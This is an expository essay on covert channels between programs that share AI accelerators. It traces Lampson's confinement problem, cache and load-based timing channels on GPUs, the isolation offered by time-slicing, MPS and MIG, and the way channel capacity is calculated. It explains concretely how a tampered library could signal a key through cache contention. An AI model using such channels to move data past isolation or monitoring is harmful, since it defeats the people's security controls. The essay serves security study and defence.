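# The confinement problem and the capacity of covert channels on shared AI accelerators

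## Programs that share a GPU and must not communicate

A covert channel is a path by which two cooperating programs pass information in violation of a system's security policy, through a mechanism not designed for communication. Researchers have studied them since the early 1970s, first on time-shared mainframes and later on ordinary processors and cloud servers. Covert channels also arise on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in modern AI, because GPU cluster operators often let several customers share one device.

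Suppose two tenants, which may be customers or teams, share a cluster. The first serves a language model to its own clients, and its job holds an encryption key, the clients' prompts and the model weights. The job also loads a numerical library that an attacker has tampered with. The library runs with the job's permissions, so it can read the key, but the cluster's firewall blocks every connection from the job to the outside. The attacker then becomes the second tenant by renting a share of the same GPU under another name, and runs a program there with an ordinary internet connection. If the library can get bits across the chip to that program, the firewall no longer protects the key. *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2017) described this use of a GPU, in which a program without network access passes data to another program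 that can send it off the device.

The library is the sender and the rented program is the receiver. Keeping the library from passing information to anyone except its caller is the problem Butler Lampson named confinement in 1973. We assume throughout that the sender and receiver are already in place. Getting the library into someone else's job and getting the cluster's scheduler to put a second program on the right GPU are real obstacles for an attacker, but neither affects how much information the two can exchange once they are there. Naghibijouybari and colleagues made the same assumption about placement, reasoning that no standard way of sharing GPUs in the cloud had yet emerged.

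### Why access control does not help

The key could also leak through a failure of access control. Suppose the GPU's driver gives the second tenant a block of memory that the first tenant has just released, without erasing it first. The second tenant's program can then read the first program's data directly. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) put weak memory isolation among the "architectural" attacks and note that GPUs have historically lacked safeguards against leftover data that CPUs have. Such a fault breaks a rule that the system was supposed to enforce, and an engineer can repair it, in this case by clearing the memory before reassigning it.

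A covert channel breaks no such rule. Han and Talbot (2026) give the standard example in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*. It uses a cache, which is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. The hardware divides the cache into sets, and data from each address can go into only one of them. The receiver first fills one set with its own data. To send a 1, the sender loads enough of its own data into that set to push the receiver's data out; to send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then reads its data again and times the read. A slow read means the bit was 1, because the data had to come from further away, and a fast read means it was 0.

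On NVIDIA's Tesla K40C, an old GPU, the sender can fill one set of the first-level constant cache with four loads. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that this cache holds 2 kilobytes in 64-byte lines, with four lines per set. It therefore has eight sets, and addresses 512 bytes apart map to the same one. The sender fills a set by reading through its own 2-kilobyte array in strides of 512 bytes.

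An access-control mechanism decides whether a program may read or write a given address. In the exchange above, both programs use only their own addresses, so the mechanism correctly permits every request. The bit is encoded in how long a permitted request takes, which permissions don't control. Naghibijouybari and colleagues warn that covert channels can also get around sandboxes and tools that track where sensitive data flows, because the secret itself never moves from one program's memory to the other's.

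A side channel uses the same kinds of hardware effect, but the information comes from a victim that leaks it by accident. Encryption software is the usual victim. Common GPU implementations of the cipher AES look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and the time a lookup takes depends on which positions the threads touch. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker predicts the timings and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measurements. Han and Talbot recovered a full 128-bit AES key in this general way, using timing effects inside the GPU's load/store unit that no earlier attack had used.

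Wang and Oswald class covert channels as a subtype of side channels. That is reasonable for cataloguing hardware effects, but the difference matters a good deal for confinement. The owner of an honest encryption routine can rewrite it so that its timing no longer depends on the key. This does not help against the tampered library, whose author wants the timing to depend on the key and can choose the effect that gives the clearest signal, repeat lost bits, and agree on a code with the receiver beforehand. A system that leaks very little by accident may therefore still let two cooperating programs exchange a great deal of information.

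### The parts of a GPU

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. The programmer splits it into blocks of threads, and the hardware assigns each block to one of the GPU's compute units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The K40C had 15 SMs, and recent data-centre GPUs have over a hundred. Within an SM, the threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and all active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. In the NVIDIA GPUs that Han and Talbot studied, each SM has four schedulers, which pick the next warp to run, and one on-chip memory, whose uses include serving as a first-level (L1) cache.

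GPUs are throughput-oriented. The *Introduction* to NVIDIA's programming guide describes the design as trading some single-thread performance for much greater total throughput. A conventional processor uses many of its transistors for caches and control logic so that a thread seldom has to wait. On a GPU, when a warp needs data from memory, which may take hundreds of cycles, the scheduler instead issues an instruction from another warp that is ready. There usually is one, because each SM has thousands of threads in flight. The delay of any one thread therefore has little effect on how much work the chip completes per second.

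This has two consequences for covert channels. First, the design keeps the GPU busy only if there are enough threads to fill the waiting time, so an operator has a standing reason to add a second program when the first has too few. Second, the threads compete at a very fine grain for the units they share. Han and Talbot found that the units which check whether data is in an SM's L1 cache serve only one instruction at a time for the whole SM. Two programs on that SM therefore delay each other even in ordinary use, and a sender and receiver can use many such delays in parallel to communicate.

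An on-chip network connects all the SMs to a larger, shared second-level (L2) cache, and through it to the device memory. Wang and Oswald list 50 megabytes of L2 cache and 80 gigabytes of device memory for the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. Separate circuits called copy engines move data in and results out over a link to the host, the server's ordinary processor. Faster links may connect the GPU directly to others in the same server.

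Whether the two programs run on the same SM determines which of these parts they can use. On the same SM, they can signal through its L1 cache, schedulers or arithmetic units. Programs on different SMs still share the L2 cache, the on-chip network and the device memory. Naghibijouybari and colleagues identify the L2 cache and memory as the fallback when the hardware will not place both kernels on one SM. They observe, though, that memory bandwidth is so plentiful that a sender may struggle to cause a slowdown the receiver can measure.

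### Why operators share GPUs, and the four ways to do it

One job often leaves much of a GPU idle. NVIDIA gives the example of demonstrating or testing a small model, which does not need all 40 gigabytes of an A100, its 2020 data-centre GPU, but ties up the entire device unless it is partitioned. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes lightweight speech recognition and synthesis models that occupy whole GPUs while using a fraction of the memory. Services that answer users' requests are also idle between requests, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends GPU sharing for them. Sharing reduces this waste by letting one tenant use the capacity another leaves free, but that tenant can generally also detect how much capacity is free.

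Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* describes three ways customers can share a single GPU: time-slicing, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) and its Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG). A fourth way is to give each tenant whole GPUs and share only the rest of the server. The table shows what two tenants share under each. "In turn" means they use the same hardware at different times, and "at once" means they can use it simultaneously.

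| Resource | Time-slicing | MPS | Two MIG instances | Whole GPUs in one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMs and L1 caches | in turn | at once, unless the operator partitions the SMs | separate | separate |
| L2 cache and memory bandwidth | in turn, though copies may overlap | at once | separate | separate |
| On-chip network | in turn, though copies may overlap | at once | separate ports | separate |
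| Space in device memory | at once | at once | separate | separate |
| Link to the host | at once | at once | at once | at once where the wiring gives a common path |

Time-slicing is the simplest arrangement and needs no special hardware. Each program has a context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, and NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for MPS explains that kernels from different contexts cannot run on the compute engine concurrently. The GPU runs one context for a short time and then switches to another. The receiver therefore cannot measure simultaneous contention between the sender's kernel and its own. It can still detect whatever the sender leaves in the L2 cache at the end of its turn, unless something clears the cache first, and it may also be able to time the gaps between its own turns. Copy engines run on their own schedule, so one program's transfer may overlap with another's computation.

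According to NVIDIA's *Concepts* page for MIG, every context has its own address space, so one tenant's program cannot simply name an address in another's data. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for the software that many clusters use to place jobs, nevertheless states that there is "no memory or fault-isolation" between tenants that share a GPU by time-slicing. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* also describes the memory as shared without strict isolation. These warnings probably mean that no portion of the memory is reserved for each tenant and that one tenant's crash can affect the rest. Neither point establishes whether tenants can communicate through a covert channel, because such a channel needs no access to the other tenant's data.

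MPS lets kernels from different processes run on the GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. This uses idle capacity better, but it also gives a sender and receiver many more shared resources to signal through. NVIDIA states that each process keeps its own address space, but that all of them share memory bandwidth, caches, memory capacity and the scheduling hardware. (Wang and Oswald describe MPS as lacking separate address spaces; NVIDIA's current documentation contradicts this.) An operator can cap the share of threads that each process may use, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that the cap doesn't reserve anything for a process and that kernels from different processes may still run on the same SM.

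Programs can also arrange to run on the same SM. Naghibijouybari and colleagues worked out NVIDIA's unpublished placement rule by launching pairs of kernels and recording which SM each block ran on. The hardware spreads the first kernel's blocks over the SMs roughly in rotation, then puts the second kernel's blocks wherever room remains. On a K40C, which has 15 SMs, two kernels of 15 modest blocks each will share every SM. Both kernels ran inside a single process, so these experiments are weaker evidence about two tenants than they may seem. Han and Talbot have since signalled between separate processes under MPS, at up to 44 megabits per second on an H100.

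NVIDIA did not intend MPS for tenants who distrust each other. By default, an MPS server accepts processes from only one Linux user at a time, and a second user must wait until the first user's processes finish. An operator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA advises first making sure that isolation between users "can be safely disregarded". Two tenants therefore share a GPU through MPS only if someone has lifted the restriction or launched both jobs under one user ID. On GPUs from the A100's generation onward, the operator can also assign fixed groups of SMs to each process, in units of eight SMs on the newest chips. If no two tenants get the same group, they no longer share an SM, but they still share the L2 cache and the memory system.

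MIG also divides the memory system. It splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own SMs. On a 40-gigabyte A100, the smallest instance has a seventh of the SMs, an eighth of the L2 cache and 5 gigabytes of memory. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG, each instance also has its own ports on the on-chip network, its own L2 banks and its own memory controllers, so a tenant gets predictable speed even while a neighbour saturates its own share. This promise covers only performance, and it could hold even if a neighbour caused a delay too small for any customer to care about but large enough for a receiver to measure. NVIDIA does not list what the instances still share, but they are on one chip with one link to the host.

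The word "instance" can also mean either a GPU instance or one of the compute instances into which an operator can subdivide it. Compute instances within a GPU instance have separate SMs but share memory and copy engines, so two tenants in neighbouring compute instances are in much the same position as two MPS processes with fixed groups of SMs. An operator can also time-slice a single MIG instance among several tenants, who take turns using all of its resources.

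Tenants that each have a whole GPU share no SM, GPU cache or device memory. They still share the server, including the host's processors and memory, the switches and links that carry data between host and GPUs, and, in machines that have one, the network that joins the GPUs to each other. In 2017, Naghibijouybari and colleagues observed that programs sharing a GPU in the cloud mostly did so within one physical machine, so an attacker's placement problem was to reach the right machine. When each tenant has its own GPU, reaching that machine may be enough for a covert channel. A sender can fill a shared link with traffic or leave it quiet, while a receiver on another GPU times its own transfers across the same link. Whether two GPUs share such a link depends on how the manufacturer wired the server.

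## Lampson's confinement problem and his two answers

By the early 1970s, system designers largely knew how to stop one program from reading or altering another's data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked what could still go wrong once those protections worked. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that someone else wrote. The service may do its job badly, which leaves the customer with the wrong output as evidence for a complaint. It may also leak the data to its owner, generally without the customer seeing any sign of it. In the GPU example, the tampered library is the service, the first tenant is the customer and the attacker who rents the second share is the owner.

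Lampson wants to confine an arbitrary program, so the method has to work no matter what the service's author wrote. Confinement is allowed to break a program that otherwise works, and the system may stop a program that tries to escape.

### The leaks on Lampson's list

Lampson numbers his examples from 0 to 6, and the first four are straightforward. A service that stores data between calls can return the data when its owner next calls it. A service can also write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner may read, or send a message to one of the owner's processes.

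The bill is a less obvious way to leak data. The owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode data in the amount. If the charge can be any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, one bill can carry ten bits. Lampson thought that a restricted format could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take stronger measures. The service's computing time can leak data in the same way if the owner pays for it, so Lampson would have the customer pay.

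The next example uses a file lock. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. Suppose the owner can write to a file that the service can only read. The service opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the file for writing, and if the system refuses, the bit was 1. The service never changes the file. Two more files synchronize the programs. The service opens one to signal that a bit is ready, the owner's program opens the other to signal that it has read the bit, and both close their files before the next bit. The service can send a stream of data this way, and neither program needs a clock.

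The last example is the most relevant to GPUs. An operating system moves fixed-size blocks of memory, called pages, between main memory and disk as programs need them. A service that causes a lot of this traffic slows down the other programs on the machine, and the service's owner can run one of those programs and measure its speed. Unrelated programs also affect the speed, so the channel is noisy. Lampson points out that a suitable code will still get the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance, though the rate may be very low.

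It was not always low in practice. Van Vleck recalls on Multicians, a website about the time-sharing system Multics, that around 1976 he told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a large Multics machine at MIT under average load. The second process typed out whatever someone typed into the first, a few seconds later and at the speed of a teletype. The sending process either read certain pages of a public file or did not, and the receiving process timed its own reads of the same pages to learn whether they were already in memory. Occasionally the two fell out of sync and an X appeared in place of a letter. The method is close to the cache exchange described above for GPUs, with main memory in place of the cache.

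Lampson sorts his examples into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Covert channels, such as the effect on system load, were never meant to carry information. He counts the file lock as storage because the system has to record that the file is open. His use of "covert" is narrower than today's. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, later researchers also called storage channels covert and treated the misuse of legitimate channels as a separate subject, information hiding.

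### The rules, and what each one assumes

Lampson builds his solution from a series of rules. The first is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps no information within itself from one call to the next. He takes this for granted, since most systems of the time could easily enforce it.

Total isolation, which means that a confined program makes no calls on any other program, is then enough to ensure confinement. Lampson defines a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes, so the rule also forbids requests to the operating system, or supervisor. It even forbids the implicit calls that occur when the program waits for a disk, needs a page or reaches the end of its time slice. The rule has to go this far because a program can leak data through a file lock or its paging rate. But hardly any useful program can do without the supervisor, and Lampson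 calls the rule "quite impractical".

The transitivity rule is less strict. A confined program may call another program if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson means that the customer believes the supervisor will neither leak the data itself nor help a confined program leak it. The second condition is much harder to meet, because even a supervisor written by honest people fails it if the service can use page traffic to slow down the owner's program.

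Lampson meets that condition with masking, in which the caller must determine everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admits that it seems absurd to let customers set their own bills, but compares the arrangement to a purchase order, in which the buyer states a price and the seller may refuse the job. The seller can publish a formula that the customer or a trusted intermediary uses to compute the price. Because the service doesn't choose the amount, it cannot encode anything in the bill. For the paging channel, the customer would specify a paging rate.

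The last step is enforcement, in which the supervisor must make the program's behaviour match the customer's specification. Suppose the customer specifies 50 page transfers a second. If the service causes 30, the supervisor adds 20 pointless ones, and if it tries to cause 80, the supervisor makes it wait. The owner's program therefore always measures a load of 50. Lampson calls this "conceptually straightforward", and for one known channel it is, but it assumes that the supervisor can control the service's use of the resource at least as finely as the owner can observe it. If the supervisor only counts transfers per second, the service can still send data by varying their spacing within each second.

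Enforcement is also wasteful. The supervisor can delay a program or add useless work, but it cannot make the program run faster. A customer who does not want the service to stall must therefore specify close to its peak demand and pay for that all the time. Van Vleck describes similar waste on Multics, where closing the processor-time channel would have required the scheduler to reserve time slots for programs with more secret data and leave the processor idle whenever they did not need them.

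### Whether anyone can list every channel

Lampson says that a trustworthy supervisor must guard against every possible leak, and that its designer must enumerate all the channels and then block each one. He expects their number to be surprisingly large but finite, yet says "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Instead, he treats his own examples as a sufficient list for what he calls a plausibility argument.

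His claim that a trustworthy supervisor is possible therefore depends on the list of channels being complete. If it is, masking and enforcement will confine the service. A designer might block every channel in a real system, but neither the designer nor the customer could know it, and a malicious service needs only one channel that the designer missed. Lampson shows how to close a channel once someone has found it, but he does not show that anyone could establish that a whole system is confined, which is what the customer wanted. In his summary, he claims only that it "might be feasible" to implement his principles.

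Millen encountered this problem early on. He had just proved that the design of an experimental secure kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal set of rules about which programs may read and write which data. At a meeting, the kernel's designer then explained that a program with secret data could use up the disk quota and a program without clearance could detect this. The proof was presumably correct for every object in the model, but the model did not include the remaining disk quota.

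Sharing nothing avoids the need for a list. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, agree that identifying all the channels in a shared system is generally infeasible. They describe a system with separate hardware for each level of secrecy and no electronic connection between the parts, which they consider inherently free of covert channels. This is total isolation applied to whole machines. It avoids Lampson's objection that programs need a supervisor, because each machine has its own, but people must then carry data between the machines by hand. Proctor and Neumann accept that this is often too slow or expensive, and recommend a compromise in which each processor handles only one level, while specially designed disk drives and network units serve several.

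### Accepting some leakage

Lampson's second answer, given in a single sentence just before his summary, is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. Enforcement may take a lot of resources, so a customer who is willing to accept some leakage can have the supervisor bound the capacity instead, which takes fewer. Masking and enforcement aim to eliminate covert channels by reducing their capacity to zero, while bounding is rate limiting, which leaves a channel in place but keeps its capacity below a chosen figure. Much of the later argument about covert channels is over whether to attempt elimination or rate limiting.

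The paging example shows why limiting a channel is less wasteful than eliminating it. Suppose the supervisor permits two paging rates, one high and one low, and lets the service switch between them only at the start of each minute. The service can run at the low rate when it has little to do, so the system wastes less work. The owner can learn at most one bit a minute from the paging rate. A customer who accepts this leak instead of insisting on elimination must also ask how long the service will run and how much harm each bit could do.

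Bounding makes the list of channels somewhat less important, because a designer can safely overlook a channel that is slower than the limit. But someone still has to show that the overlooked channels are slow. Limiting the paging channel to one bit a minute protects very little if the service can send a thousand bits a second through an unlisted channel.

Proctor and Neumann also doubt that many customers should accept slow leaks. They allow that such leaks may be tolerable when the data will stop being secret before it gets out, as with some tactical military information, or when the owner can put a price on it. Otherwise, they argue, the limit only makes the attacker wait longer. This objection seems right for a short secret that stays valuable for years. It is weaker for a very large secret, which can take so long to leak that it loses its value or the attacker loses access to the machine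 first.

### Lipner and virtual time

Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) separated the leaks that access control can stop from those that depend on time. For storage leaks, he proposed proving that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write information where a formally stated security policy forbids it. Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* identify the relevant rule as the *-property of the Bell-LaPadula model, which stops a program that can read secret data from writing to any object that less-cleared users can read. This rule blocks the permanent file, the temporary file and the message directly. It also blocks the file lock if the designer treats the lock's state as an object. Finding all such objects is difficult, but according to the slides, Lipner considered it possible.

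The leaks through system load remained. The receiver of such a leak has to detect that something took longer than usual, so Lipner proposed giving each program only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. For example, a program's clock could advance by one tick for each instruction it executes and stop while it waits. When the owner's program requests a page, the page arrives after 2 milliseconds if the service has been quiet and after 20 if it has been busy. The program's clock shows the same reading in both cases. Virtual time therefore hides differences in the sender's behaviour from the receiver instead of removing them, as Lampson's enforcement does.

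Removing the system clock would not be enough. Lipner's point, as Shmatikov summarises it in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, is that a program can also judge time by counting the instructions it has executed. If the owner's program could keep computing while it waited for the page, it could measure the delay this way. The system would have to suspend the program during every wait, or hold back every result until a virtual time fixed in advance and late enough for the slowest case. Either way, the machine would lose much of the benefit of doing several things at once. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes Lipner's conclusion that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", whereas closing the storage and legitimate channels has little effect on efficiency.

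Lipner also doubted that virtual time could work completely, because users can tell time without the system. A person with a watch can note when each line of output appears. To prevent this, the system would have to control when output leaves the machine as well as what the program can observe inside it. According to the Purdue slides, Lipner concluded that closing these channels may well be impossible where programs share physical resources.

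His optimism about storage also needs some qualification. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes a channel that arises because UNIX does not let programs remove a directory that contains files. A program with secret data can send a bit by leaving a file in a directory or taking it out, and a less-cleared program can read the bit by trying to remove the directory. A designer could close the channel with little loss of speed by changing the rule, but existing software may depend on the current rule.

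### Storage channels and timing channels

Researchers gradually stopped using Lampson's classes and instead divided covert channels into storage and timing channels. In 1983 Kemmerer gave a test for each as part of his shared resource matrix, a method for finding covert channels systematically. The matrix has a row for each shared resource and a column for each basic operation, and each cell records whether the operation can read or modify the resource. A storage channel may exist where the sender can change an attribute of a resource and the receiver can detect the change. A timing channel also requires a time reference and a way for the sender to alter how long the receiver waits. By these tests, the file lock is a storage channel and the paging rate is a timing channel.

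He and Gligor (1992), in *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, found Kemmerer's conditions for timing channels too narrow. The sender and receiver do not need to use the same resource. The sender can exhaust something that a third program needs, and if that program is ahead of the receiver in the queue for the processor, the receiver starts late. An analyst who looked only for resources that both the sender and receiver use would miss this indirect channel. Only the receiver needs a clock, which may be outside the system, as Lipner feared.

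Some channels do not fit the division into storage and timing channels. Shmatikov gives the example of two virtual machines that share a disk, whose arm serves requests in the order it reaches them as it sweeps across. The receiver first reads cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there. To send a 1, the sender reads cylinder 140, and to send a 0, it reads cylinder 160. The receiver then requests cylinders 139 and 161 together. If 139 comes back first, the arm was at 140 and the bit was 1. The arm's position is a stored value, which suggests a storage channel, but the receiver learns it only from the order in which the two reads finish, and does not need a clock to do so.

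Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, responded to such cases by allowing a channel to have both storage and timing characteristics. The distinction then describes how two programs use a channel. Gligor agrees that storage and timing channels do not differ fundamentally in theory. Two programs can turn a timing channel into a storage channel by synchronising through stored variables instead of a clock, and the reverse is also possible. Blocking one use of a shared resource therefore may not close the channel.

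Gligor makes another distinction that is more useful for deciding which channels can be eliminated. Some channels, like the one through UNIX directories, come from how designers specified an operation, and a different specification would remove them. Others come from sharing processors, buses or memory, and will appear under any specification as long as the sharing continues. Giving each processor its own cache does not remove them, because the sender and receiver can fill their caches and then compete for the connection to memory.

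Wray also offered a method for constructing all the channels in a system that have timing characteristics, and argued that together with Kemmerer's matrix it could find every channel. Wray (1992) repeats the argument in a journal version. If Wray is right, Lampson was too pessimistic about enumeration. However, any such search can cover only the parts of the system that the analyst can describe. The technique of He and Gligor examines the source code of the trusted software, and they state that it cannot find channels that depend on the hardware configuration. Even within the source code, no general procedure can decide whether two pieces of code always take the same time. They therefore make the conservative assumption that any two branches differ in timing, which produces false alarms that an analyst must sort out by hand.

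### The supervisor of a shared GPU

On a shared GPU, the supervisor's job is split among the driver, the hardware that places blocks on SMs, the warp schedulers, the caches and the memory controllers. A load that goes to the shared L2 cache plays much the same role as a page request in 1973. The tampered library cannot compute without these parts, so total isolation would require giving the tenant its own GPU and removing any shared path through the server.

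Under the transitivity rule, the customer must instead trust all of them. Gligor noted that an analyst who works from reference manuals has to treat processors as "black boxes". A GPU customer has to treat most of the chip the same way, including the unpublished rule for placing blocks on SMs. Trusting the manufacturer to be honest is not enough, because the library can still use an honestly designed cache to signal to its neighbour.

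Masking would require the first tenant to specify in advance how many blocks its job runs, how much memory traffic it produces and when. A language model service cannot easily do this, because its load depends on what its clients ask. The tenant could specify its peak load throughout, but something would then have to generate the missing traffic, and the job cannot be relied on to do so because the tampered library runs inside it. The operator can decide when a tenant's turn begins and which SMs or MIG instance it gets, but only the manufacturer can change how the warp schedulers and caches respond from one cycle to the next.

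Lipner's remedy fits a GPU even less well. While one warp waits for memory, a program can time that wait by counting in another. Suspending the whole program at every wait would remove this timer, but it would also remove most of the GPU's advantage. The attacker's program also runs on a rented machine with an ordinary internet connection, so a computer elsewhere can record when the program's messages arrive.

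Hiding time would still leave some channels open. *Memory DisOrder* describes a leak that needs no timer and affects six processor architectures, including GPUs. Processors sometimes carry out memory operations out of program order, and these reorderings can act as a signal between programs. The paper says that rigorous countermeasures are difficult to develop because reverse-engineering the responsible hardware interactions across all the devices is not feasible. An operator who had listed every shared cache and queue and hidden every clock could still have missed this channel.

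## How the capacity of a covert channel is defined and calculated

Lampson's second answer was to bound the capacity of the covert channels, which requires a definition of capacity and a way to calculate it. Both come from communication engineering. Claude Shannon defined capacity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), whose simplest examples are teletype and telegraphy. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Telegraph engineers try to get close to that rate, while security analysts try to keep it low for covert channels.

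### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a value before learning it. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains entropy as average surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so a toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, and the entropy, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.469 bits. Lampson's bill, with 1,024 equally likely amounts, has an entropy of 10 bits.

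Mutual information measures how much the receiver learns about the channel's input X by seeing its output Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The last term is the average uncertainty about the input that remains after the receiver sees the output. It is zero if the output always reveals the input, in which case the receiver learns all H(X) bits. The receiver learns nothing if the output is independent of the input.

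The sender usually cannot change the noise but can choose how often to use each input. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves, measured in bits per use of the channel. Multiplying it by the number of uses per second gives bits per second. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and that no code can do this at rates above capacity.

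The standard example is the binary symmetric channel. In each time slot the sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the wrong bit with probability e, independently of every other slot. In the cache exchange described earlier, such an error occurs when a third program pushes out the receiver's data although the sender did nothing. Suppose the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, which is the best choice here because the channel treats them alike. The input then has an entropy of 1 bit. After seeing a bit, the receiver knows that it is right with probability 1 − e, which leaves an uncertainty of

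H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With R slots a second, the capacity is therefore C = R(1 − H(e)).

With 1,000 slots a second and an error probability of 0.1, H(0.1) is 0.469 and the capacity is 1,000 × (1 − 0.469) = 531 bits a second. This is less than the 900 bits that arrive correctly each second because the receiver does not know which 100 are wrong. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the channel carries 333 bits a second, of which 2.8% are still wrong. Five copies reduce the errors to 0.9% and the rate to 200 bits a second. Better codes than repetition can get arbitrarily close to 531 bits a second with an arbitrarily low error rate.

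| Probability that a bit is wrong | Capacity at 1,000 slots a second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 bits a second |
| 0.01 | 919 |
| 0.1 | 531 |
| 0.4 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The capacity reaches zero only when the error probability is exactly one half. This gives a precise form to Lampson's remark that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance. (Above one half the capacity rises again, because the receiver can reverse every bit.)

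Older standards call this quantity bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang object that bandwidth already means the range of frequencies W that a continuous signal occupies. The capacity of such a signal is W log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the signal's power and N is the noise's power. A signal with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz has a capacity of 2,000 bits a second if P/N is 3 and 4,000 if it is 15.

### A shared machine as a channel

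A shared computer, unlike a telegraph line with its one input and one output, has many users who act in no fixed order. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) showed how to treat such a computer as a channel from one user to another. In Millen's model, each input comes from a particular user and moves the machine to a new state, and each user can observe an output that depends on the state. The sender is X, the receiver is Y and any other user is Z.

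Millen divides time into trials, each ending when Y receives an output. The channel's input is everything X has done since Y's previous output, which may be nothing or a long sequence of actions. The actions of all other users in the same period, including Y's own, form a second sequence, V, which acts as the noise. In the cache exchange, a trial ends when the receiver times its read. The input is the set of loads the sender has made since the last read, and V contains the loads of the receiver and any third program.

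Goguen and Meseguer had proposed a strict standard for such machines in 1982, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees later. Formally, user X does not interfere with user Y if, for every possible sequence of inputs from all users, deleting X's inputs leaves Y's final output unchanged.

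Nobody can check every sequence, so a proof works with single steps. In Gligor's description, the analyst decides which parts of the machine's state Y is allowed to see, and treats two states as equivalent if those parts are the same in both. The analyst then proves that Y's outputs depend only on the visible parts, that X's inputs never change those parts, and that any input turns equivalent states into equivalent states. Together these guarantee that X's actions never affect what Y sees, however long the machine runs. In 1993 no automated tool could carry out such a proof for a system of significant size. Like Millen's proof about the secure kernel, the proof covers only what is in the model, so it does not rule out timing channels if the model omits how long a read takes.

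Millen's theorem connects noninterference to capacity. If X does not interfere with Y, and X's inputs are independent of the other users' inputs, V, then the mutual information I(X;Y) is zero. Noninterference means that deleting X's inputs does not change Y's output, so the output depends only on V. Since V is independent of X's inputs, the output is too, and I(X;Y) = 0. The independence assumption is necessary because a third user could get the same secret from an authorised source and act on it, and Y's output could then be correlated with X's inputs even though X had no influence on it. Millen excludes this case because the correlation comes from the users and not from the machine.

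The converse is false. Millen's counterexample is a machine whose whole state is one bit, initially 0. Every user can read the bit and has a single command, "flip", which reverses it. X interferes with Y, because Y reads a 1 after a single flip by X and would have read a 0 without it. X sends a 1 by flipping the bit once and a 0 by doing nothing. Y can compare the bit with its last reading to tell whether the total number of flips since then was odd or even. If the other users made an even number of flips, Y gets the value X sent, and if they made an odd number, Y gets the opposite.

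This is again the binary symmetric channel, where e is the probability that the others made an odd number of flips. Its capacity is 1 − H(e) bits per trial. If nobody else flips the bit, X can send one bit per trial. If the others make an odd number of flips in a tenth of the trials, the capacity is 0.531 bits per trial. If odd and even are equally likely, Y is equally likely to read 0 or 1 whatever X does, so the capacity is zero despite the interference.

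The machine is identical in all three cases, so its capacity depends on what the other users do. In the last case, the capacity is zero only while Y doesn't know how many flips Z made. Y can undo their effect if it knows the number, even without controlling the flips, so an attacker who rented a third share of the machine and ran Z as well would restore the full bit per trial. A busy neighbour on a GPU offers the same kind of protection, which lasts only as long as the receiver cannot find out what the neighbour is doing.

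Millen calls noninterference pessimistic for this reason. Requiring it means assuming that every other user may be known to the attacker or under the attacker's control. He contrasts it with a 1986 model by Sutherland, in which information flows only if an observation rules out some possible input. When Y sees only the bit, no reading rules out any input from X, because the other users might have made one more flip. By Sutherland's definition, then, no information flows in the flip machine, even where X can send 0.531 bits per trial. The two definitions err in opposite directions on the same machine, and calculating the capacity resolves the disagreement only for someone who knows how the other users behave.

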